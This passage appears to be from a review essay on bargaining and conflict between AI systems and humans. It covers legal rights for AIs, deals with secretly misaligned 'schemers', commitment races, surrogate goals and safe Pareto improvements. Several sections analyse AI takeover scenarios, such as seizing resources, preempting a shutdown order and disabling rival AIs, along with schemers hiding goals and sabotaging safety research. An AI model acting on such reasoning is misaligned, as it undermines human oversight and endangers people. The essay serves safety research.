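A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it and nobody to bring a suit. But courts can enforce ordinary sales, so Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Each trade benefits both sides, and trade can continue only if both survive. Once each side expects to gain more than 2,000 from future trade, peace is worth more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

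Attacking remains the best response for a side that expects to be attacked, so peace also needs some mutual trust. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would help build that trust by showing that people intend to cooperate. Trade must also have no known end, because near the end neither side would have much future trade left to lose.

An AI that did everything better than people could still gain by buying their work, according to the standard argument from *comparative advantage*, which compares how much each party gives up by doing a task. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost work. An accountant would take an hour but charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers, because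 running repair robots would use chips it needed for more valuable work. The more it could do with each chip, the more it would gain from the arrangement.

This stops working if people need the same resource that the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that is short of energy and more efficient than people at every task. It would do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

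Comparative advantage also shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them. A dominant AI could instead take their land, energy and machines. The lawyer can't take over the accountant's office, so she never has to weigh the tax return against the building. An AI that could seize people's resources with little effort or risk would make that comparison, and people would be safe only if their work was worth more to it than everything they used. Trade therefore protects people much better when attacking them is also difficult or risky.

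Even a side that is almost sure to win can lose a lot by attacking. If Alice's losses from fighting Bob rise from 0.001 to 0.1 and the odds of winning stay the same, the most that Bob can get from a deal rises from 0.011 to 0.11. Bob might raise her losses this much if he could wreck the prize while being defeated, as retreating armies burn their own crops. Salib and Goldstein argue that to avoid such losses, an AI would need weapons that were cheap, left resources intact, and worked too fast for anyone to respond. An AI could be much more intelligent than people for some time before it had such weapons.

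If Alice attacks Bob, other strong agents that are watching may fear that they are next, or may care about Bob for their own reasons. *The Polarity Problem* (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, 2023) points out that small states often have influence as members of coalitions, and suggests that people could too if there were several superintelligences. But to protect Bob, the other agents would have to offer or threaten something that mattered more to Alice than what it could take from Bob. If Alice cheated Bob because Bob couldn't check Alice's promises, agents that can check them may still expect Alice to treat them honestly. People could also suffer as bystanders if the strong agents fought each other.

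### Deals between developers and AI systems

Developers are now the stronger side, since they can retrain or delete their models. They may still have reason to bargain, because control over a model does not automatically give them honest information about its goals or its best effort on work they can't check.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025, considers AI systems that secretly have goals their developers did not intend and act strategically to achieve them. Suppose one of these schemers has less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting control over the future, and expects a more capable model with different goals to replace it soon. It would have little reason to rebel. Developers could offer it a stake in the future if it reveals its real goals, reports security flaws and stops sabotaging safety research. A foundation with its own trustees could hold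 most of the payment until someone can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. The deal would benefit both sides by making it less likely that a later AI takes everything. But a later AI with a good chance of taking over might ignore such an offer.

The price depends on how the AI feels about risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) first considers an AI that values every extra unit of resources equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from trying, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. The paper therefore recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last. In its main example, having w dollars is worth

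1 − e^(−0.01w)

to the AI, which can never be more than 1. A 50% chance of enormous wealth is then worth about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 is enough to make cooperation slightly better. Paid as a continuing wage, this would be about 10 cents a day.

The result depends on the AI believing that people are more likely to keep their promise than its own plan is to succeed. If it thought that rebellion had a 60% chance of success and that the chance of being paid was still only 51%, no sum would be enough. Developers would also need to have successfully trained the AI to be risk-averse, which they could not take for granted if its other goals had gone wrong.

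People's control over an AI makes it harder for them to earn its trust. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes how easily people with so much control over AI systems can deceive them. An AI that receives a generous offer may suspect a test. Redwood Research suggests that developers build a record of kept promises, starting with deals in which they can check the AI's work and pay at once. One company's staff may also lack the authority to promise what the AI wants most, such as resources in the distant future.

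Even a credible offer could fail because of timing. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if capabilities grow very quickly, deals may be worth making only for a short period. Before that period, developers can get what they want through ordinary control, and afterward the AI is so powerful that they can't offer it enough. If capabilities jump suddenly enough, there might be no such period.

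### When the balance of power is changing

Growing capability can prevent agreement even when both sides have something to offer and know everything about each other. Suppose there are two prizes worth 1 each, one now and one later. Bob is currently the stronger agent, but Alice is improving. If they fight now, Bob wins both prizes with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. Bob can therefore expect

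0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If they keep the peace, the most that Bob can get now is the whole first prize. By the time they divide the second, Bob's chance of winning a fight will have fallen to 0.2, at the same cost, so a fight will be worth only 0.1. Alice will be the one making the offer, and will offer just enough to avoid a fight. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + (0.2 × 1 − 0.1) = 1.1

to Bob, who does better by attacking now.

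Both agents lose by fighting. Alice can expect only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the fight, and the two payoffs add up to 1.8 out of a possible 2. If they could enforce a split of 1.4 for Bob and 0.6 for Alice, each would gain 0.1. But even if Bob took all of the first prize, Alice would still have to hand over 0.4 of the second, when by then 0.1 would be enough to prevent a fight. Alice can promise the 0.4 today, but both agents know that Alice will have no reason to keep the promise.

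More persuasive arguments from Alice wouldn't solve this, because Bob isn't mistaken about anything. Alice needs a way to commit to its future behavior, perhaps through merger or a program that others can inspect. Slower growth would also help. If Bob's later chance of winning fell only to 0.5, peace could be worth up to 1.4 and Bob would have no reason to attack. In this example, peace is possible if Bob's later chance of winning is at least 0.4.

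Goldstein thinks that people and AI systems could easily end up in this position, with humanity as the declining side. He expects a large shift in power because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve themselves. He compares the situation to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop a rival before it grew stronger. With AI, people might strike first by ordering a system to shut down, and an AI that expected such an order might act before they gave it.

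Some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI would be weaker in every later dispute if it accepted an off-switch, and stronger if people let it improve itself a little. Goldstein compares this to a quarrel over high ground, where whoever gets the land also gains a military advantage.

His remedies include limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and more trade between people and AIs. Trade can help only if the declining side expects to keep enough of the proceeds. Suppose peace would let Alice and Bob produce an extra 0.4 in the second period. Bob would need at least half of this to prefer peace. But in the second period, Bob's alternative to Alice's offer would still be a fight worth 0.1 to him, so Alice could keep the whole 0.4. Legal rights might protect Bob's share, unless Alice had become strong enough to ignore them.

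Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its rights to gather resources until it was too strong to need anyone. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on improving its own capabilities without human oversight. They also argue that without rights a conflict would come almost at once, so at worst rights would delay it. But a delay could leave people worse off, since they might have some chance of winning an early conflict and none of winning a later one.

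Goldstein's model assumes that humanity and AI can each act as a single group. In practice, a developer, a government and several AI systems might have different interests, and some people might side with an AI against other people. These divisions could make a joint attack less likely, but they would also make it harder for either side to keep a promise that depends on all its members.

### How long dominance lasts

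Before it became dominant, an AI would usually have to go through a period in which others could still stop it. During that period it might need cooperation from its developers, other AI systems or governments, and it could lose the chance to go further if it bargained badly.

It might not stay ahead afterwards, either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first AI able to disable all its rivals could do so before the next one was ready to defend itself. It succeeds if

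attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second AI is 15 days behind, it is ready on day 18 and survives. If it is 60 days behind, the first AI wins easily. They tentatively suggest that an attack may well take less time than a defence, which would favour a single winner, though they also note that defenders may gain the advantage as both sides invest more. The simple model treats every completed defence as a complete success, which real defences may not be.

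If the second AI survives, the first still has an advantage over people and weaker systems, but now has an equal that it can't easily defeat. The range of possible deals between the two may be wide, and bargaining badly could lose the first AI a great deal. A dominant agent can therefore do without bargaining skill only when dealing with weaker agents, and only while it stays dominant. An agent that has always been able to take what it wanted might have little practice when it first has to bargain with a rival.

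## The case that skill cannot prevent every failed bargain

Even well-practiced rivals could fail to reach a deal. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. The American and Soviet governments both saw nuclear war as a catastrophe, probably worse than complete surrender, but they still came close to fighting one in 1962. Torges argues that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed peace, because some obstacles to agreement have little to do with how well either side bargains.

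Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) lists the ways agents can end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative, even if each always chooses what it expects to serve its goals best. They may have private information that they can't or won't reveal. They may be unable to make binding promises. The prize may be indivisible, with no way to hold a lottery for it. They may settle into a stable but wasteful pattern when a better one is available. They may aim for different good outcomes, which Clifton calls *miscoordination*. Or one may refuse to cooperate for fear that others will punish cooperators. Clifton considers the list complete apart from some implausible edge cases.

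Very capable agents might overcome secrecy and broken promises by inspecting copies of each other and binding themselves to agreements, but they could still fail to coordinate.

### Several good outcomes

Torges's main example is a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Alice and Bob each choose a concert. Both would rather go together than alone, but Alice prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell:

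| | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose they choose without talking, and neither has reason to expect the other to give way. In one equilibrium, each picks its own favourite 60% of the time. They then meet only 48% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get by meeting at the other's favourite.

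If they can talk, they can toss a coin, which gives each an average of 2.5. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, point out that every impartial standard leads to this answer, where "impartial" means that it makes no difference which player is which. They then consider a lopsided version:

| | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
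| Alice: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach now gives the largest total payoff, 5 compared with 4 for Stravinsky, while Stravinsky gives equal shares. A coin toss between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product, the quantity Nash's rule maximizes. All three choices are efficient, and a respectable principle supports each one.

Suppose one developer trained Alice to seek the largest total and another trained Bob to seek an equal split. Alice goes to hear Bach, Bob goes to hear Stravinsky, and both get nothing. This can happen even when neither agent is greedy. If the developers had swapped standards, Alice would have gone to Stravinsky and Bob to Bach. Each would have given up its own favourite, and they would still have missed each other.

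Talking can't produce a deal unless someone gives way. Torges imagines two agents dividing territory. One makes a final offer, and if the other refuses, they go to war. The second agent might refuse an unfair offer even though war is worse for it, because a policy of refusing such offers discourages others from making them. An AI could learn this policy in competitive training or by imitating people who have it.

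Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with small learning agents. Agents that had trained separately usually cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the lopsided concert game, separately trained agents did a little worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard, and much worse if they followed different ones. In a third game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents punished partners for trying to follow a different impartial standard, which they mistook for cheating. These agents were far simpler than current language models, which could at least discuss the disagreement.

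The researchers also built agents that could switch standards when they noticed a partner following a different one. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But a flexible agent ends up following whatever standard a stubborn one insists on. In the lopsided game, a flexible Alice gets 2 instead of 4 if Bob accepts only equal shares.

### Different starting beliefs

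Torges's other problem concerns *priors*, the beliefs agents hold before they see any evidence about each other. Suppose Alice threatens to do $100 of damage to Bob's project unless Bob hands over $30 worth of computing time. Bob should refuse if the chance that Alice will carry out the threat is below 30%. Bob trained among agents that mostly bluffed, so it puts the chance at 20% and refuses. Alice trained among agents that took threats seriously, so it expected Bob to comply and made the threat binding. Alice does the damage, although both agents reasoned correctly from what they had learned.

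Many priors are reasonable, and Torges thinks no rule an agent could apply by itself would single one out. In machine learning, a system's priors may depend on the random numbers that training started from, or on which opponents it happened to meet. More evidence would usually bring two agents' beliefs closer. But an agent's past behaviour may fit several theories of what it would do in a crisis, and there may be few crises to learn from.

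People seem to differ in similar ways. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. According to research that Torges cites, average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies of such games have also found less cooperation between people from different cultures than between people from the same culture. Torges treats this last finding as weak evidence, since ordinary distrust of strangers could also explain it.

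### Bargaining over how to bargain

Intelligent agents that foresaw these problems would try to agree on a standard. But a standard favours one side or the other, so the agents would have to bargain over which one to choose.

Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 hours of computing time to divide, Bob can use at most 50 of them, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 50 hours each. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule, a well-known alternative, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could possibly get, which is about 67 hours for Alice and 33 for Bob. If they disagree about which rule to use, they are in effect disagreeing about who gets the 17 hours between the two results. They could look for a principle to choose between the rules, but that principle would also favour one of them, and Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

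One reply is that sufficiently reasonable agents would deliberate until they found principles both could accept. Impartial standards do rule out many outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the second pair, but no impartial standard would select it. Both agents also have a strong reason to settle, since they would lose far more than 17 hours if they failed to agree.

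Deliberation may still not settle the remaining disagreement. Nash's condition about narrower ranges implies that Bob's limit of 50 hours shouldn't matter, because Nash's rule would not have given Bob more anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule breaks that condition but meets another, that nobody should lose out when the available payoffs improve. Both conditions sound sensible, and a superintelligent Alice can see at once which one would gain it 17 hours. Agents might talk their way to agreement if they wanted to find the best principle, but agents trained to win would argue for whichever principle gave them more. Torges answers the reply by saying that training may not favour agents that want to find the best principle. That is a good reason to doubt that agreement is guaranteed, but we can't infer from it how often agents would fail to agree.

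Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to choose a standard because they know less about whom it will favour. In the computing example, suppose two developers don't know which of their agents will be able to use all the hours. Each developer's agent will get 50 hours on average under either rule, so neither developer has much reason to hold out for one. Both can see that any shared rule is better than a conflict. Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding disasters than about winning the last bit of a surplus. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a similar opportunity for the United States and China, which might agree to share future resources while neither knows which will dominate.

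Developers could coordinate their training methods so that their systems bargain compatibly, or build one system together. They could also test new systems against existing ones. But Torges doesn't expect these steps to succeed automatically. In a close race, each developer may have fixed its methods before seeing the other's. Developers that release one version after another may accept some failures, hoping the other side will adapt first.

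### The race to commit first

Bach or Stravinsky becomes easy if one player moves first. Once Bob learns that Alice is already at the Bach concert, he does best to join her. But each agent wants to be the one that moves first.

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller know each other's limits, whoever makes a firm offer first wins. But if they bargain by letter and an offer binds its author on signing, both may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment can't deter it from making its own.

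Schelling writes that qualities such as intelligence, skill in debate and military strength are "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining and "often have a contrary value". For example, a threat cannot deter an opponent who is not intelligent enough to understand it. Similarly, an agent that is very good at discovering other agents' commitments and responding sensibly to them gives those agents a reason to commit against it.

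Kokotajlo (2019) applied this to AI in *The Commitment Races problem*. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. It will also make such threats when it expects others to give in. It therefore wants to commit itself before it learns what others have done, even if more thought would produce a better commitment. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and go to war. In the computing example, Alice would insist on 67 hours and Bob on 50, and each would regard the other as the bully.

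Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this. He replies that the pressure to commit early cuts short the thinking that would reveal the danger. Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats, but people also find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by editing its own code. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, and others have thought them easy to avoid. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent can avoid them simply by not simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. Days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

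Two agents can lock in incompatible demands without making any mistake in their calculations. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, and a conflict would leave each with $10. Bob thinks there is a 75% chance that Alice will settle for 30%, and a 25% chance that Alice will insist on half. Demanding half would bring Bob a safe $50. Locking in a demand for 70% is worth

0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 55,

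so Bob does that. Alice, meanwhile, thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will ask for half and a 40% chance that Bob will ask for 70%. Settling for 30% would bring Alice a safe $30. Locking in a demand for 50% is worth

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34.

Alice therefore commits to demanding 50%, the two demands are incompatible, and each agent gets $10. Better arithmetic would not have prevented this, because the agents needed either to know more about each other before committing or to have commitments that worked differently.

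### Commitments that depend on each other

DiGiovanni's 2026 model describes how agents could get into this position. Each agent eventually commits to a *program* that sets its demand and its fallback. As in program equilibrium, each program can respond to the other agent's program. The model divides the encounter at the first moment when each agent knows exactly which program the other has committed to. The programs do the bargaining after that moment, so the agents make their important choices before it.

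In the earlier phase, an agent can restrict its future program, for example by committing never to accept less than half. It can also do this indirectly, by handing its remaining decisions to a successor or adopting a particular decision theory. It can spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit, and it can open or close channels for learning about the other agent's commitments.

Conditional commitments prevent some fights but not all of them. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50%, and fights if they disagree. Alice therefore takes the whole prize if Bob's program always yields, and splits it evenly if Bob's program asks for half. But if Bob's program is committed to demanding 70%, the two still fight.

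An agent might close its channels to defend itself. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet make it binding. Bob could commit to a high demand in the meantime, hoping that Alice will learn of it and adapt. If Alice can show that it won't check for such commitments, Bob has less to gain by making one. But Bob may close its channels too, and the two agents are then in the position of Schelling's letter writers.

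Most bargaining theories assume that the parties reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best reply to what the other actually does. Alice's demand for 50% and Bob's demand for 70% are not an equilibrium. If Alice had known Bob's demand, it would have asked for 30%, and if Bob had known Alice's, it would have asked for half. A theory that assumes equilibrium therefore rules out this kind of failure. DiGiovanni drops the assumption because the agents may be wrong about each other's commitments when they choose their own.

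In the model, every commitment is fully credible and there is no private information, so more honest or reliable agents would not necessarily avoid the problem. Clifton warns that a greater ability to commit could even increase the danger, because agents could lock in more demands. DiGiovanni leaves out reputation and developers' choices, both of which might make conflict less likely, and doesn't estimate how often clashes would occur.

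### Softening a clash

Alice could plan to withdraw its demand if it discovers a conflict with Bob's. But Alice might not do this, because Bob has good reason to demand more if it expects Alice to back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that has published much of the work on this problem, makes this argument in an April 2026 research agenda. A good remedy has to limit the damage from conflicting demands without rewarding the agent that caused the conflict.

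Clifton suggests layers of commitments. If the agents' main demands conflict, they try a second bargaining procedure, then a third if that fails. Suppose the second procedure is a coin toss that decides whose demand they follow. With demands of 50% and 70%, Alice would get $40 on average and Bob $60, instead of $10 each. But each dollar that either agent adds to its demand now raises its own average by 50 cents, so both will demand everything and the coin toss will decide the whole division. That is much better than a war, but an agent that expects to do better under a different second procedure has reason to commit to that one instead. Layers work only if both agents have them, can verify them, and eventually reach a procedure they share.

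A reader of DiGiovanni's post proposed punishing a clash in proportion to its size. Suppose Alice and Bob each demand 51% of the prize. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which the destroyer's own final share falls short of its demand. Both end up with 47%, so an overlap of two points destroys 6% of the prize, or three points for each point of overlap. If Alice demanded 50% and Bob 70%, she would end up with 10% and he with 30%. The proposal requires both agents to do a precise amount of damage and then stop, which may be difficult in a real conflict.

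*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed a rule that wastes less. Suppose Alice and Bob will play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, and defecting throughout gives them 8 each. Bob offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if Alice cooperates in all four, which would give Alice 9 and Bob 14. Alice would do better than the 8 she gets if both defect throughout, but she should refuse, because if she accepts, other agents that can predict this will offer her the same terms.

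Suppose Bob sincerely believes that 11 for Alice and 13 for Bob is fair. If Alice accepts, Bob gains a point from a standard that favours it. Yudkowsky's solution is for Alice to accept a deal such as 10 for Alice and 11 for Bob. Bob then gets less than the 12 it would have had under Alice's standard, so it doesn't gain by disagreeing. Bob can accept for the same reason, since Alice gets less than the 11 Bob considers fair. Together they lose 3 of the 24 points available, whereas mutual defection would lose 8.

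In the dispute over $100, Alice would accept only deals that gave Bob less than $50, and Bob only deals that gave Alice less than $30. They might settle on $28 for Alice and $47 for Bob, leaving $25 unused. The penalty for demanding too much has to be large enough to discourage it. If one opponent in ten would give in to a demand for 70%, asking for half is better for Bob only if the other nine would leave him with less than about $47.80 when he demands 70%. If a quarter would give in, the limit falls to about $43, so the other agents have to waste more as the share of opponents who give in rises.

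Both sides must follow the rule, because if Bob has committed unconditionally to demanding 70%, he and Alice will still end up in a fight. They must also start with ideas of fairness that are close enough to each other, and not adjust them to suit the opponent. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has some way to identify a fair result. Each agent also needs to know the other's alternatives, because a smaller deal at an unfairly low price doesn't punish Bob if he can make several such deals with different agents.

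### Surrogate goals

Agents could instead make the conflict less harmful. For example, an agent could acquire an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, so that others will threaten that goal instead of something valuable. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it *surrogate goals* in a 2017 blog post.

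Suppose Bob threatens to wreck Alice's project, worth $100, unless Alice pays $30. Carrying out the threat would cost Bob $10. If Alice pays 80% of the time, it loses $44 on average:

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44.

Bob gains 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = $22 on average. Now suppose Alice's owner makes Alice strongly dislike computer simulations of clouds, and running one would cost Bob $9. Bob can demand the same $30 and threaten to run one if Alice refuses. If Alice still pays 80% of the time, Bob gains $22.20 on average, slightly more than before. Alice's owner loses only $24 on average, because the project survives even when Alice refuses.

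Alice has to respond to the new threat just as it would to the old one. Giving in less often would send Bob back to threatening the project, while giving in more often would attract more threats. Bob must be able to verify that Alice really has the new goal. The simulation should also require nearly as much from Bob as the attack would have, since a threat that required very little might be worth making in cases where the original was not.

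The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that dislikes clouds has a reason to avoid provoking cloud threats. But if Alice first fixes its demands and then hands over to a successor that dislikes clouds, Alice can be as stubborn as it likes without suffering the consequences. Bob would have little reason to accept that arrangement.

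### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalised the idea. In their version, people hand a negotiation to delegates and change the game the delegates play. The people don't need to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

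Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied versions that rely on promises whose breach would be visible afterwards. In one of these, the players first play a *token game*, in which they simply announce moves, having promised to act in the real game according to the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players and apply the method to a version of Chicken. Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Bob can also concede completely, which gives Alice 8 and Bob 0. Bob would never choose this by itself, because swerving is always better for Bob. These are the payoffs in the other cases, with Alice's first:

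| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the token game, Alice and Bob each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices at the same time. If Alice wrote "dare" and Bob wrote "swerve", Bob swerves in the real game and Alice pays him 3, leaving her with 5 and him with 3. If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash in the real game and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. Each then gets −2 on average, instead of the −9 from a certain crash.

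The token game moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so the players face the same strategic problem as before. In both games, daring is better if the other player's chance of daring is below one in six. Alice and Bob should therefore play both games the same way, and both do at least as well in the token game whatever happens. They can agree to switch to the token game even if each is sure that the other will swerve.

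If Bob can't concede, payments between the players no longer help, because every outcome except a crash already gives the largest possible total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside investor. The players promise never to crash in the real game. If both write "dare", they instead pay the investor 24 in total, which leaves each with the same loss of 9 as a crash. An investor who thinks each player has a one in six chance of daring should pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, for this contract, and the players can split that sum in advance. The investor must not influence how the players play, and the players must not learn anything about each other from the price.

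Agents that can read each other's programs could use a similar method called *renegotiation*. They keep their original demands, but if these clash, they look for an outcome that is better for both than conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of agents that simulate a war and honour the result. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to win a simulated war for the whole $100, each would get $50 on average, whereas a real war would leave each with $10.

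That could encourage them to demand more. Originally, demanding 70% was worthwhile for Bob only if he believed Alice was more than 67% likely to settle for 30%. If a clash is worth $50 to him, any chance at all is enough. Alice should therefore agree to the simulation only if Bob's demand is no higher than it would have been without her agreement. Checking this means finding out what Bob's program would have done in a situation that never arose, which is harder than checking what it did.

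*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which agents would choose to renegotiate out of self-interest. Its method leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. If Alice demands 50% of $100 and Bob demands 70%, Alice would get at least $30 and Bob at least $50. The reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's: an agent can safely offer the other side a fallback that is no better for that side than giving in would have been. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would respond to different programs, and don't expect others to bargain harder against agents that renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying how far these assumptions can be relaxed.

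Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. When demands of 50% and 70% clash, guaranteeing the agents $30 and $50 leaves $20 to argue over. Torges's regress recurs here, but less is at stake because failure at this point need not mean war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several methods on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size they tested. Allowing payments made token games useful far more often, but also tended to make the choice among improvements more contentious, because the players could shift the gains between them.

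The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers will accidentally rule them out. A hasty commitment could do this, as could a sensible-looking safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. In April 2026 the group reported that the models it had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material. Newer models may reason better, but they would have to do so before making a binding demand.

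## The case that negotiating demands can outrun capability

The remedies for clashing commitments demand a lot of the agents that use them. For example, before Alice accepts a simulated war in place of a real one, it has to work out what Bob's program would have demanded without that agreement. Agents that can't read each other's programs never face this task. More capable agents may also face harder negotiations because they have more to trade, more partners and more ways to bind themselves. If these demands grew faster than the agents' ability, the agents could become better negotiators and still reach worse agreements.

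Good deals could become harder to find, even if the other side is no more skilled. Or the deals could stay the same while the other side improves, so that an agent has to keep improving just to get equally good terms. Greater capability helps with the first problem, but it gives an agent no advantage in the second if the other side improves equally.

### Deals that multiply

Suppose Alice and Bob are negotiating ten issues with five options each. They have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible deals, and an eleventh issue would raise this to almost 49 million. Extra parties add to the problem. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 coalitions of two or more. Twenty agents can form only 190 pairs, but more than a million coalitions.

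These counts can overstate the difficulty of finding a good deal. If the value of each issue doesn't depend on the others, each agent has only 50 values to consider, one for each option, and the two can find the largest joint value by settling the issues one at a time. This may not work when issues interact. For example, a computing cluster and the data to train on may each be worth little to Alice without the other.

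Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved how much communication such interactions can require. They consider a set of separate items that two agents want to divide so as to get the most joint value. In the hardest cases, the agents have to exchange as much information as a full list of one agent's values for every possible bundle of items. Two items make three bundles, and these values show why the agents can't skip any of them:

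| Bundle | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster only | 60 | 70 |
| Data only | 30 | 40 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Every division of the two items has a joint value of 100. If the cluster alone were worth 61 to Alice instead of 60, giving Alice the cluster and Bob the data would yield 101, more than any other division. The agents can't rule this out without checking that number, and the same is true of every other number in the table.

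With 30 items, the list has more than a billion entries. Computers can now send that many numbers easily, though Nisan and Segal described doing so as beyond any human or machine. At a billion numbers a second, sending the list would take about one second. Each new item doubles the list, so 60 items would take more than 36 years at the same rate. A thousandfold improvement in the agents' capacity lets them handle only about ten more items.

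This result assumes honest agents with no limit on how fast they can think, and counts only the messages they need. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make that number manageable. Two agents can always get at least half the maximum joint value by giving everything to whichever of them values the whole collection more. But Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that guarantees more than half needs a number of messages that also grows exponentially with the number of items.

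### One trade at a time

AI agents might avoid the long list by exchanging programs. If a short program can compute Alice's values, she could send it to Bob, and he could calculate how much she values any bundle. But Bob would still have to search for a good deal, and that search can be very hard.

Agents can keep a search manageable by moving one item at a time and accepting only trades that raise the joint value, with payments so that nobody loses. But they can then miss a better allocation. Suppose Bob owns two processors, each worth $3 to him. Alice can use them only as a pair, which is worth $10 to her. Moving both would raise the joint value from $6 to $10, but moving one would lower it to $3, so the agents won't make the first trade.

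Dunne, Wooldridge and Laurence (2005) studied the problem of deciding in advance whether a chain of these trades leads from one division of the items to a better one. They proved that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that computer scientists generally expect no method to solve quickly in every case. Dunne and Chevaleyre strengthened the result in *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning*. They showed that when each agent's values are given as a short program, the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, as are some classic problems in automated planning.

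Even when a chain of trades exists, it may be too long to use. In *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, Dunne (2005) constructed cases in which the length of the shortest chain grows exponentially with the number of items. An agent that looks only a few trades ahead may refuse an item that would become useful much later. Dunne also found deals that a given number of agents can make in one step, but that take exponentially many steps if each trade is limited to one fewer agent. If each trade is limited to two fewer, no sequence of trades can produce the same result.

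### Limited time to think

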